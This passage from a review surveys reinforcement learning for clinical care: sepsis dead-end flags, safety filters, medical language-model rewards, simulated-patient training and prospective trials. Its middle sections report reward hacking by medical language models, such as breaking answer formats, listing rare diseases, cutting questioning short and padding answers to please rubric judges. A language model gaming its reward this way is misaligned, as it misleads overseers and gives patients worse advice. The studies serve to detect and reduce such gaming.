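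A medical dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do. The method's safety condition is that if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with a probability of at least 80%, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. Nobody can observe dead-ends directly, so the team trained two Q-functions without discounting:

- Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise
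- Q_R, with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise

With exact values, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. It equals 1 if the treatment makes death certain. The team proved that a policy meets the safety condition if

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

This limit is loose unless death is nearly certain. The policy could still choose a treatment 70% of the time even if it raised the lowest achievable risk of death from 5% to 30%. In practice, the warnings matter more than the formula. The system raises a red flag when Q_D is below −0.25 and Q_R is below 0.75.

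The study used 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, including 1,881 who died, and held out a fifth of them for testing. Twenty-four hours before death, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The estimated values began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. At that point, the treatments given had clearly lower values than the best five of the 25 available.

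The flags are associated with death in these results, but this does not establish that the flagged treatments caused it or that it was unavoidable. Confounding by indication could produce the same pattern. A threshold of −0.25 corresponds to an estimated risk of only 25%, and the 2.7% amounts to about eight of the 282 test patients who died. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method at another hospital, and they left the question of cause to future work.

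They warn against using the flags on their own to deny anyone treatment. If doctors stopped treating patients whom the system had flagged as being in a dead-end, those patients would die and the prediction would appear correct. It is safer to use the flags as a prompt to look at the patient again. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the idea to drugs that can damage the kidneys, with a system that issues early warnings and advises against high-risk drugs.

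### Where rules fall short

Safety rules prevent only the hazards their designers anticipated. The AI Clinician's recommendation for the woman recovering from bypass surgery would have passed every numerical limit described here for sepsis. It recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours, or 212 mL an hour, which is below the fluid overload threshold of 240 mL an hour. The vasopressor dose of 0.13 was far below the maximum, and so was the increase from zero. The recommendation was dangerous because she had signs of fluid in her lungs, which none of the rules check. Festor and colleagues list heart failure and fluid in the lungs among the hazards that a complete system would still need to cover.

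Rules also go out of date or conflict with each other. The initial fluid volume in the American quality measure, 2,100 mL for a 70 kg adult, would exceed Fang and colleagues' hand-written limit of 2,000 mL if a patient received it within four hours. A hospital can correct a filter by editing one number, but a penalty used in training stays in the policy until someone retrains it. A ban is also unsuitable where exceptions are common, as with patients who need high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. Strong evidence of benefit can outweigh a penalty, and clinicians can reject a recommendation that a rule has forced.

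The most serious objection to a filter is that it can leave a poor policy uncorrected. Suppose that, because of confounding or small samples, a policy's Q-values always rise with the vasopressor dose. If a filter forbids doses above 0.65, the policy will probably choose the highest dose still allowed, because the same faulty Q-values rank the remaining options. The violation rate would be zero, but patients would still receive too much of the drug.

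Researchers should evaluate the policy and the filter together, because each decision the filter changes leads to states that the policy alone would not have reached. They should also report how often the filter intervenes. A filter that changes one decision in a thousand corrects rare errors, but when it has to change one in five, as in Zhang and Mi's system, the policy has not learned the guidelines. There is then little reason to trust its recommendations on matters that the guidelines leave open.

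## Rewards for medical language models and conversational agents

A language model acts by producing text, such as an answer, a question to the patient or an order for a test, whereas a dosing policy chooses from a short list of treatments. Another language model often plays the patient, so the model being trained can learn by trial and error without harming anyone. It can test the choices it overrates, which eases the problem of rare treatments, but the outcome then depends heavily on the reward and on how realistic the simulated patient is.

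Software can supply the reward when an answer is checkable. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for the correct result of a medical calculation and 0 for anything else. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical language model trained with rules of this kind for checkable answers and, for other answers, a reward model trained on preferences. A second language model can also judge each answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

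### Learning by comparing attempts

Most of this work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a case and let it produce several answers or whole dialogues, often eight.
2. Score each attempt with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

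If four of eight dialogues score 0.8 and four score 0.4, the results of step 3 are +1 and −1. Every word in a dialogue gets the same number, so GRPO reinforces a pointless question in a successful dialogue as much as the question that settled the diagnosis. If all eight dialogues score the same, the model learns nothing from that case. GRPO also cannot reinforce behaviour that appears in none of the dialogues.

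### Right answers by the wrong route

A model can earn a reward for correct answers without doing what its designers wanted. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied models that had to reason about exam questions in one marked section and answer in another. Some responses put the bare answer in the reasoning section or reasoned outside it, so the researchers penalised both. In a small Qwen model, violations fell from 23% to 5% on the exam used for training and from 45% to 20% on a different exam. In a small Llama model, they fell from 11% to 6% on the training exam but rose from 32% to 36% on the other. Each test had only 200 questions, and the rules that set the penalties also counted the violations, so a model could lower the count by rewording its answers.

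*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models added rare diseases to every case, or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The remedy is to compare each diagnosis with similar but wrong ones from the original case notes, and to penalise it as too vague if it matches most of them.

### When only the final decision counts

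Murphy and Saenz examined how rewards change the way a model gathers evidence. In their simulations, a 4-billion-parameter medical model asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. The tasks are emergency assessment, medication refills and the dosing of blood thinners. The reward is

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions)

where U is a hand-written value for taking that action given the patient's true condition. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researchers could also calculate the best possible policy.

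The table shows scores on 60 new cases per task. The second-to-last column adds back the amount deducted for asking questions, so it measures only the value of the decisions. "Information credit" is an extra training reward for reducing uncertainty.

| Task and training | Questions | Score | Score without question costs | Score on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: untrained | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.33 | 0.160 |
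| Emergency: outcome reward only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.34 | 0.098 |
| Emergency: with information credit | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.38 | 0.157 |
| Refills: after supervised training | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.40 | 0.195 |
| Refills: outcome reward only | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
| Refills: with information credit | 1.6 | 0.415 | 0.46 | 0.043 |
| Dosing: untrained | 2.8 | −0.022 | 0.06 | 0.396 |
| Dosing: outcome reward only | 1.4 | −0.012 | 0.03 | 0.627 |
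| Dosing: with information credit | 2.7 | −0.036 | 0.04 | 0.556 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the average score and shortened the dialogue in all three tasks. In the emergency task, more than half of the gain came from asking fewer questions. In the dosing task, the decisions got worse, but asking fewer questions still raised the average score. High-risk scores fell in two tasks and rose in the dosing task, but Murphy and Saenz attribute the rise to aggressive treatment after little questioning.

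In one simulated abdominal emergency, the best policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In half of its attempts, the model trained on outcomes took the shortcut of asking one question and admitting the patient, which scored 0.17.

In the emergency task, the policy that maximises the reward asks 3.9 questions on average, while the trained model asked 1.8. More careful questioning would therefore have earned a higher reward, although Murphy and Saenz describe such shortcuts as exploiting the reward. Training with GRPO produced an easy improvement but not a better one that requires several good questions in a row. High-risk patients also had little influence on training because, judging by their frequency in the test sets, only about 10 to 20 of the 300 training cases were high-risk.

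The high-risk figures for the emergency task come from two test cases, though the researchers repeated the training three times. The refill result comes from seven high-risk cases and one training run. The evidence that dialogues became shorter is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the harm.

### Paying for evidence

The information credit uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty about the patient's condition:

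training reward = U − 0.03 × (number of questions) + λ × Σ (H before each answer − H after it)

In the emergency task, this gave better decisions than the outcome reward alone. The share of moderate-risk cases where at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score rose from 38% to 67%, but on high-risk cases the model did no better than before training.

Murphy and Saenz call this reward dense, but GRPO still receives one total for the whole dialogue. The intermediate entropies cancel, leaving λ × (entropy at the start − entropy at the end). All eight attempts begin with the same patient, so the credit rewards only greater certainty at the end. Potential-based shaping involves a similar cancellation but requires the final potential to be zero. If the researchers had set it to zero, every attempt would have received the same credit, which would have had no effect on GRPO's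 updates.

Rewarding certainty can also discourage a model from discovering an emergency. Suppose a patient seems 95% likely to be low-risk, and one answer raises the chance of high risk to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so with the λ of 0.2 used in the emergency task, the formula subtracts about 0.10 from the reward, more than the penalty for three questions. The model can recover this loss only by asking enough further questions to resolve the uncertainty. In the high-risk cases, it asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions in total.

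The right λ depends on the task. In the dosing task, the model asked 1.2 questions at λ = 0.03 and 4.1 at λ = 0.2, whereas the best policy asked about three. At λ = 0.1 it asked close to the right number, but its decisions were worse than the untrained model's. In the refill task, the credit did not preserve the careful questioning that the model had learned from supervised examples.

The researchers also trained questioning and decision-making separately. The high-risk score in the emergency task reached 0.248 partway through training, then fell back to 0.158. Meanwhile, the model asked up to five questions and over-investigated patients with minor problems.

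Information credit also did not repair gaps in earlier training. When the supervised examples contained no high-risk emergencies, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no such choices to reinforce. With 30% of those examples restored, information credit raised the high-risk score from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-ideal attempt in 12 fell from 100% to 14%.

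### Rubrics that reward saying more

Penalising each question an agent asks makes dialogues too short, but rubric rewards tend to make answers too long because most add up points for separate criteria. For example, under a hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that includes the advice to take a sick baby to hospital and meets three other criteria scores 0.4, while an answer that omits this advice but meets six criteria with minor tips scores 0.6.

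*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model, using two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. The "coverage" score uses detailed criteria of the kind that rewarded the model in training. The "appropriateness" score uses physicians' consensus criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded the answers on both sets.

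| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training the model with a reward that added up points made its answers four times as long. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text.

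ProRubric, the proposed remedy, gives points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them and makes none of a short list of disqualifying errors, such as delaying urgent care. It recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. Giving a single score for the whole checklist recovered about as many, but both methods remained well below the original model. Training the model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage, but lowered the score on a medical exam benchmark from 65% to 60%. ProRubric caused almost no loss on that benchmark.

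The researchers could see the problem before training by editing answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

Reward failures sometimes result from the judge's grading errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained medical models with a weak judge and a strong one, then used three leading models to check the results. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credits that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

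Training with the strong judge did not solve the whole problem. The checkers preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

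Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of appropriateness to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points. Both explanations fit the evidence. Changing only how the points are combined recovered about a third of the loss, and missing criteria could explain the rest.

### ResidencyRL

The most ambitious system of this kind comes from Google. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on about 57,000 invented cases, in consultations of up to 60 turns. The same model played the patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the result. The reward is

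R = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 each for history-taking, communication, documentation and style) − penalties

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The reward function subtracts 3 points for recommending a contraindicated treatment and 2 for inventing clinical information. It also subtracts points for long consultations, from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40, because without this penalty the model worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms. Consultations grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training because the function rewards thorough history-taking and has no length penalty before turn 30. In contrast, consultations got shorter under a penalty for every question.

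Some simulated patients withhold important information. One patient with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and reveals only if asked that it is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling. In 2,583 adversarial cases, patients may play down an emergency, deflect direct questions or resist going to hospital. In these cases, the model also loses 3 points for missing a warning sign and 2 for omitting a critical question. Total penalties are capped at 3, so a model that has already missed a warning sign loses nothing more for also recommending a dangerous drug.

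| Test | Cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cases: good diagnosis | 200 | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial cases: missed warning sign | 200 | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial cases: missed critical question | 200 | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| AMIE multi-visit cases: management reasoning | 120 | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| AgentClinic, from exam questions: correct diagnosis | 215 | 81.4% | 85.6% |
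| AgentClinic, from hospital records: correct diagnosis | 200 | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD consultations: correct free-text diagnosis | 1,273 | 58.1% | 62.8% |

After training, the model gave a "good" diagnosis to 14 more patients in 200 on adversarial cases, and the confidence intervals overlap. A "good" diagnosis is one that scored at least 4 out of 5 from the judging system that supplied the training reward, so this result mainly confirms that the model learned what the judge rewards. Missed warning signs fell by more, but the model still missed a warning sign in nearly a third of these cases. Under-triage did not improve; the rate was 4.0% before training and 4.5% after.

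AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are more independent, because they use their own cases, simulated patients and scoring. Liévin and colleagues report gains there, but these are not statistically significant. On 300 cases from oncology, a specialty absent from training, the trained model won 43% of comparisons and lost 19%, with no clear difference in safety.

The strongest evidence comes from physicians who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model produced them. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of pairs. The automatic scores were biased towards the trained model, favouring it by a median of 0.31 points even in the 12 pairs where the physicians did not prefer it.

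### What simulated patients leave untested

The physicians found 99 of 100 simulated encounters realistic, but ResidencyRL does not test whether treatment works, because its patients do not get better or worse in response to the model's plan. The judge scores the plan against a reference instead. The model never receives the results of tests it orders, and it cannot examine patients or hear that one is breathless. The training patients were all English-speaking and based in the United States.

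A simulated patient reveals a hidden fact when the model asks the right question, but real patients may not know the name of their pill, may give the wrong one, or may lose patience. Cancer specialists who reviewed the trained model noted that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

Errors that the models share are harder to spot, because Gemini models wrote the cases, played the patients and graded the consultations. If they share a misconception about how a disease presents, training will reinforce it and the automatic scores will go up. Only tests with real patients can show how much this matters.

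### What carries over from dosing, and back

Banning actions still works well when the actions are clinical orders. *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* describes a policy that blocks infeasible actions. The policy avoided over 96% of harmful actions and took 75% of the indicated ones. Researchers need to report both numbers, because a policy that did nothing would avoid every harmful action. Free text is harder to filter, since there is no complete list of dangerous sentences and a judge that looks for them can make mistakes.

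Keeping the model close to its starting point can also limit what it gains from training, as it does in sepsis. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty for departing from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. In sepsis, the constraint that Satija and colleagues placed on a policy trained on survival removed most of the policy's apparent gain.

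Like dosing policies, conversational models need a measure of success that differs from the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 HealthBench examples and testing on the other 1,000. This checks performance on new questions, but the test rubrics have the same design as the training rubrics, so a policy that exploits that design could still score well.

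The editing test could also help with dosing. Researchers could edit a real patient's record, for example by inserting the kind of lactate swing that earns reward under the SOFA and lactate formula, and then recalculate the total reward. That would expose the flaw before anyone trained a policy.

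## What has been tested with clinicians and patients

Almost everything known about these policies comes from stored records and simulators. Zhao sets out the evidence a policy needs as a six-rung "evidence ladder": a clinically sensible formulation, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. The first four need no new patients. Passing a later stage does not fix a fault in an earlier one. For example, if a trial measures only blood pressure, a policy trained to raise it will probably succeed, and the trial will not reveal that the reward was wrong.

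### From silent running to routine use

The top two rungs cover several stages, and each can reveal failures that earlier stages cannot. A retrospective test at another hospital, like VentPilot's, comes before all of these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The policy reads live records, but the treating clinicians do not see its advice | Missing or late data, and advice that arrives after the decision |
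| Simulated ward | Clinicians treat a mannequin or a recorded patient with the advice on screen | Clinicians who follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
| Limited decision support | Clinicians see advice for real patients and can reject it | Disrupted work, and poor advice in states that patients reach because of earlier advice |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients receive care guided by the policy | Advice that does not help patients, despite good retrospective estimates |
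| Monitoring after launch | The hospital tracks advice, overrides and outcomes | Rare harms, gradual decline, and changes that the policy itself causes |

Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 08:00 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 09:10. If a research database files the result under 08:00, a policy tested on that database can use it at 08:30. If the same policy were running silently on the live record, the result would not be available at that time. Silent running cannot show whether the policy's advice is good for patients, because nobody acts on the advice.

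A randomised trial can test whether a system improves patients' outcomes, because random assignment makes the groups similar even in ways nobody recorded. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on retrospective data but worsened patients' outcomes in use.

Zhao argues that actions that take effect immediately and are hard to reverse need stronger evidence. A badly timed reminder does little harm, so an algorithm can learn cautiously from the people who receive it. Much more evidence is needed before an algorithm chooses vasopressor doses for patients.

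### The AI Clinician's prospective studies

The AI Clinician's team at Imperial College London planned two studies in British hospitals. The first, XP1, ran the system in two NHS trusts but hid its advice from the doctors on duty, according to the Health Research Authority's summary, *AI Clinician XP1*. Off-duty intensive-care doctors saw batches of patient data instead, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the second study's registry entry. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15 for XP1.

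XP2 was to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. The aim was to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. Its target of 64 participants, which includes both doctors and patients, is far too small to detect an effect on survival. The plan excludes patients who are not receiving full active treatment, so the system would not give advice on people in comfort care.

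It is unclear whether XP2 ever started. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as not yet enrolling. *AI Clinician XP2*, AI Analytics' copy of the entry, retrieved in June 2026, lists a planned completion date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown". There appear to be no published results on how patients fare when doctors act on the AI Clinician's advice.

### Trials of insulin doses and reminders

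Testing has gone further in diabetes. *RL-DITR*, the insulin-dosing system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went through a bedside review and then a small trial. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report a randomised trial of a system from a team that shares members with RL-DITR's. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tested daily text messages encouraging people to take their diabetes tablets.

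| Study | Size and design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR bedside review | 20 inpatients, no control group | Agreement: share of dosing plans that doctors adopted | 77.5% at the second review |
| RL-DITR trial | 16 inpatients, 5 days, no control group | Patients' average daily glucose | Fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Ying and colleagues | 149 inpatients, 5 days, randomised | Patients' time with glucose in range | 76.4%, compared with 73.6% under senior doctors |
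| Lauffenburger and colleagues | 60 patients, 6 months, randomised | Behaviour: tablet-taking, measured by electronic pill bottles | 74.3%, compared with 67.7% without messages |

The RL-DITR trial shows that the system can run on a ward and that doctors will use it, since they adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. No patient had severe low glucose, but 16 patients are too few to rule out an uncommon harm. The fall in glucose is weak evidence of benefit, because these patients were admitted for poorly controlled glucose, which would probably have fallen under any doctor who adjusted their insulin daily.

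The bedside review illustrates why doctors' agreement with the advice is a poor outcome measure. Adoption rose by 31% in relative terms, which implies a starting rate of about 59%. The researchers interpret the rise as growing trust. If the doctors were reviewing the same plans again, as the description "test–retest" suggests, the advice had not improved.

The randomised trial provides the strongest evidence here on patients' physiology. Endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the insulin doses in its comparison group. Time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the system, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system met their standard for being no worse than the doctors, but the trial did not show that it was better. The trial lasted five days and excluded people with severe heart,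 liver or kidney disease, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom insulin is hardest to dose.

The trial by Ying and colleagues may not have tested reinforcement learning. They call their system "AI-based", and the earlier work they describe resembles the RL-DITR study. But members of the same group had also tested an insulin tool that Chen, Chen and colleagues describe only as machine learning in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many methods.

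The messaging trial clearly used reinforcement learning. The algorithm chose message features, such as positive or negative framing, and learned from how often each patient opened their pill bottles. After adjustment for baseline differences, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the control group (interval 1.7 to 27.1). The unadjusted difference was 6.6 points, about half as large, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The control group received no messages, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of personalising messages from the benefit of sending any. Bottle openings are also only an indirect measure of health.

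Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme, uses an algorithm that learns while in use. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes how the algorithm decides when to send prompts and how it tries to avoid sending so many that people stop noticing them. The trial enrolled 79 people at risk of dental disease for 70 days each. It measured brushing, not dental disease, and everyone received the programme.

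None of these studies had survival or medical complications as its main outcome.

### Do clinicians catch bad advice?

Giving a doctor the final decision makes a policy safer only if the doctor recognises bad advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Each clinician chose treatments for four recorded patients, first without advice and then with three increasingly detailed displays. They could start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

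The clinicians' choices matched the system's 33% of the time without advice and about 42% of the time with advice, a difference of roughly two decisions in every 24. Explanations made the clinicians rate the system as more useful but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

The overall rate averages over large differences between clinicians. Seven ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were. The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating. They took the advice on one drug but not the other, changed the dose, or delayed part of the treatment. One planned to give fluid first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if blood pressure did not respond.

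Negotiation complicates evaluation because an off-policy estimate assumes that patients receive what the policy recommends. These patients would have received a mixture of the policy's recommendations and clinicians' decisions, which nobody had evaluated. Zhao argues more generally that once clinicians can modify or delay advice, evaluations should test the joint policy of clinician and machine.

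In the sessions, clinicians also found faults that retrospective scores had not revealed. One recommendation was for 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking the patient sooner. Eleven of the 24 wanted to examine the patient, for example by ultrasound, before deciding.

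Festor and colleagues used a simulation to measure how well clinicians catch errors, which Sivaraman and colleagues could not measure because they could not say which recommendations were wrong. The simulation placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, the physician chose doses, saw the recommendation and chose again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made those for two of the patients deliberately unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

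The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The published summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where physicians did not stop the recommendation and only asked for a senior opinion. The 92% figure therefore holds only if a senior colleague is available and rejects the recommendation. At 83%, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

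The effect of these rates on a ward depends on how common unsafe advice is. In 2022, Festor and colleagues found that about 2% of the retrained AI Clinician's recommendations were unsafe. At the rates from the simulation, physicians reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones. They would also stop about 280 of the 980 safe ones, losing more than a quarter of any benefit the policy might have.

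Physicians could stop unsafe advice less often on real wards than they did in the experiment. The physicians in the experiment had no time pressure, knew that the system had never been tested prospectively, and saw unsafe advice in a third of cases. They may pay less attention when only one recommendation in 50 is unsafe. The errors were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge could inflate the stopping rate. A simple dose limit would catch many such errors without a doctor. Human review matters most when the recommended doses are within ordinary limits but dangerous for the particular patient, as with the AI Clinician's recommendation for the bypass patient. The experiment did not test advice of that kind. However, a doctor at a real bedside can examine a patient like her, and might find the fluid in her lungs.

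Colleagues and explanations offered limited protection against unsafe advice. For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse followed a script and argued against the physician's decision. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed from stopping the advice to accepting it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

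Support from senior clinicians may help more. After seeing unsafe advice, physicians asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases, up from 40% before they saw any advice. Those who moved their doses most towards the unsafe advice tended to ask for one. A hospital that relies on human review therefore needs someone available day and night to answer these requests.

In the insulin trial, the worry is instead that physicians may have accepted advice too readily. They adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The advice may have been good enough to justify this, but the high adoption rate doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad dose. A similar concern applies to *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol in which clinicians try to tell AI-generated treatment plans from human ones. A policy could pass this test by copying doctors, including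 their mistakes, and might fail it by improving on their care.

### How use changes the data

Once doctors act on a policy's advice, that advice shapes the records researchers will use to update the policy. Overrides are the least obvious problem, because doctors tend to reject advice when a patient faces a danger that the record does not show.

In a hypothetical example, a policy recommends a vasopressor for 100 patients. Eighty are straightforward cases, and 95% of them will survive with or without the drug. The other 20 have an unrecorded complication, and 70% of them will survive either way. Doctors follow the recommendation and give the drug to the first group, but override it and withhold the drug from the second. The new records show 95% survival with the drug and 70% without it, so retraining on them would produce an estimated 25-point benefit for a drug that has no effect. The doctors'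 good judgement makes the policy look better than it is, and the retrained policy will recommend the drug more confidently, including for patients with the complication.

Heavy adoption causes a different problem, because alternative treatments become rarer in the data. If the policy's preferred dose rises to 80% of care, its penalty factor in conservative Q-learning falls to 0.25, while a former standard treatment that now makes up 20% of care has a factor of 4. The penalty originally kept the policy close to doctors' usual practice, but it now favours the policy's own earlier recommendations.

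Retraining can still correct some mistakes. If a dose looked good only because its first six patients survived, results from several hundred more will probably show the error, provided the comparison is fair. To allow such corrections, hospitals should record which version of the policy was running, what it recommended, whether a clinician saw the advice, what the patient received and the reason for any disagreement. Where doctors consider two treatments equally reasonable, choosing between them at random, with suitable consent, would keep both in the data and remove confounding from the comparison.

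### What to monitor and when to stop

Zhao recommends tracking the policy's actions, patient outcomes overall and by subgroup, uncertainty, overrides and data quality, with review, rollback or a new prospective evaluation if they change materially. Zhao does not set numerical thresholds, so each hospital would have to fix its own before launch. A workable plan might look like this:

| What to track | Warning sign | Response |
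|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Missing results, changed units or long delays | Suspend advice until the fault is fixed |
| Recommendations | Any breach of a hard safety limit | Suspend and investigate |
| Familiarity | More patients or treatments unlike those in the training data | Restrict advice to familiar cases |
| Overrides | A sharp rise or fall, overall or on one ward | Review the reasons and a sample of cases |
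| Individual harm | A serious injury that followed the advice and may have resulted from it | Suspend and investigate |
| Outcomes | Results worse than a margin set before launch, overall or in a subgroup | Withdraw the policy |
| Clinical practice | A new guideline, drug or record system | Re-evaluate before continuing |

Data faults matter especially when an algorithm keeps learning, because one bad week of data can alter later decisions. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains that in Oralytics, a separate company built and maintained the systems that supplied the app and brushing data. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the team planned an automated monitoring system for the algorithm, which they first ran in a pilot with 10 people.

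Clinicians may override a system's advice less often because the advice has improved or because they are checking it less carefully. To find out which, hospitals could repeat the simulated-ward test every year with their own staff and a few deliberately bad recommendations.

Monitoring death rates is too slow to be the main way of detecting harm. Detecting a rise in mortality from 16% to 18% takes about 5,500 patients before launch and another 5,500 after, so a hospital that treats 500 sepsis patients a year would need 11 years of data after launch. Pooling results across hospitals would shorten the wait, but only if they all run the same version of the policy and record its use in the same way.
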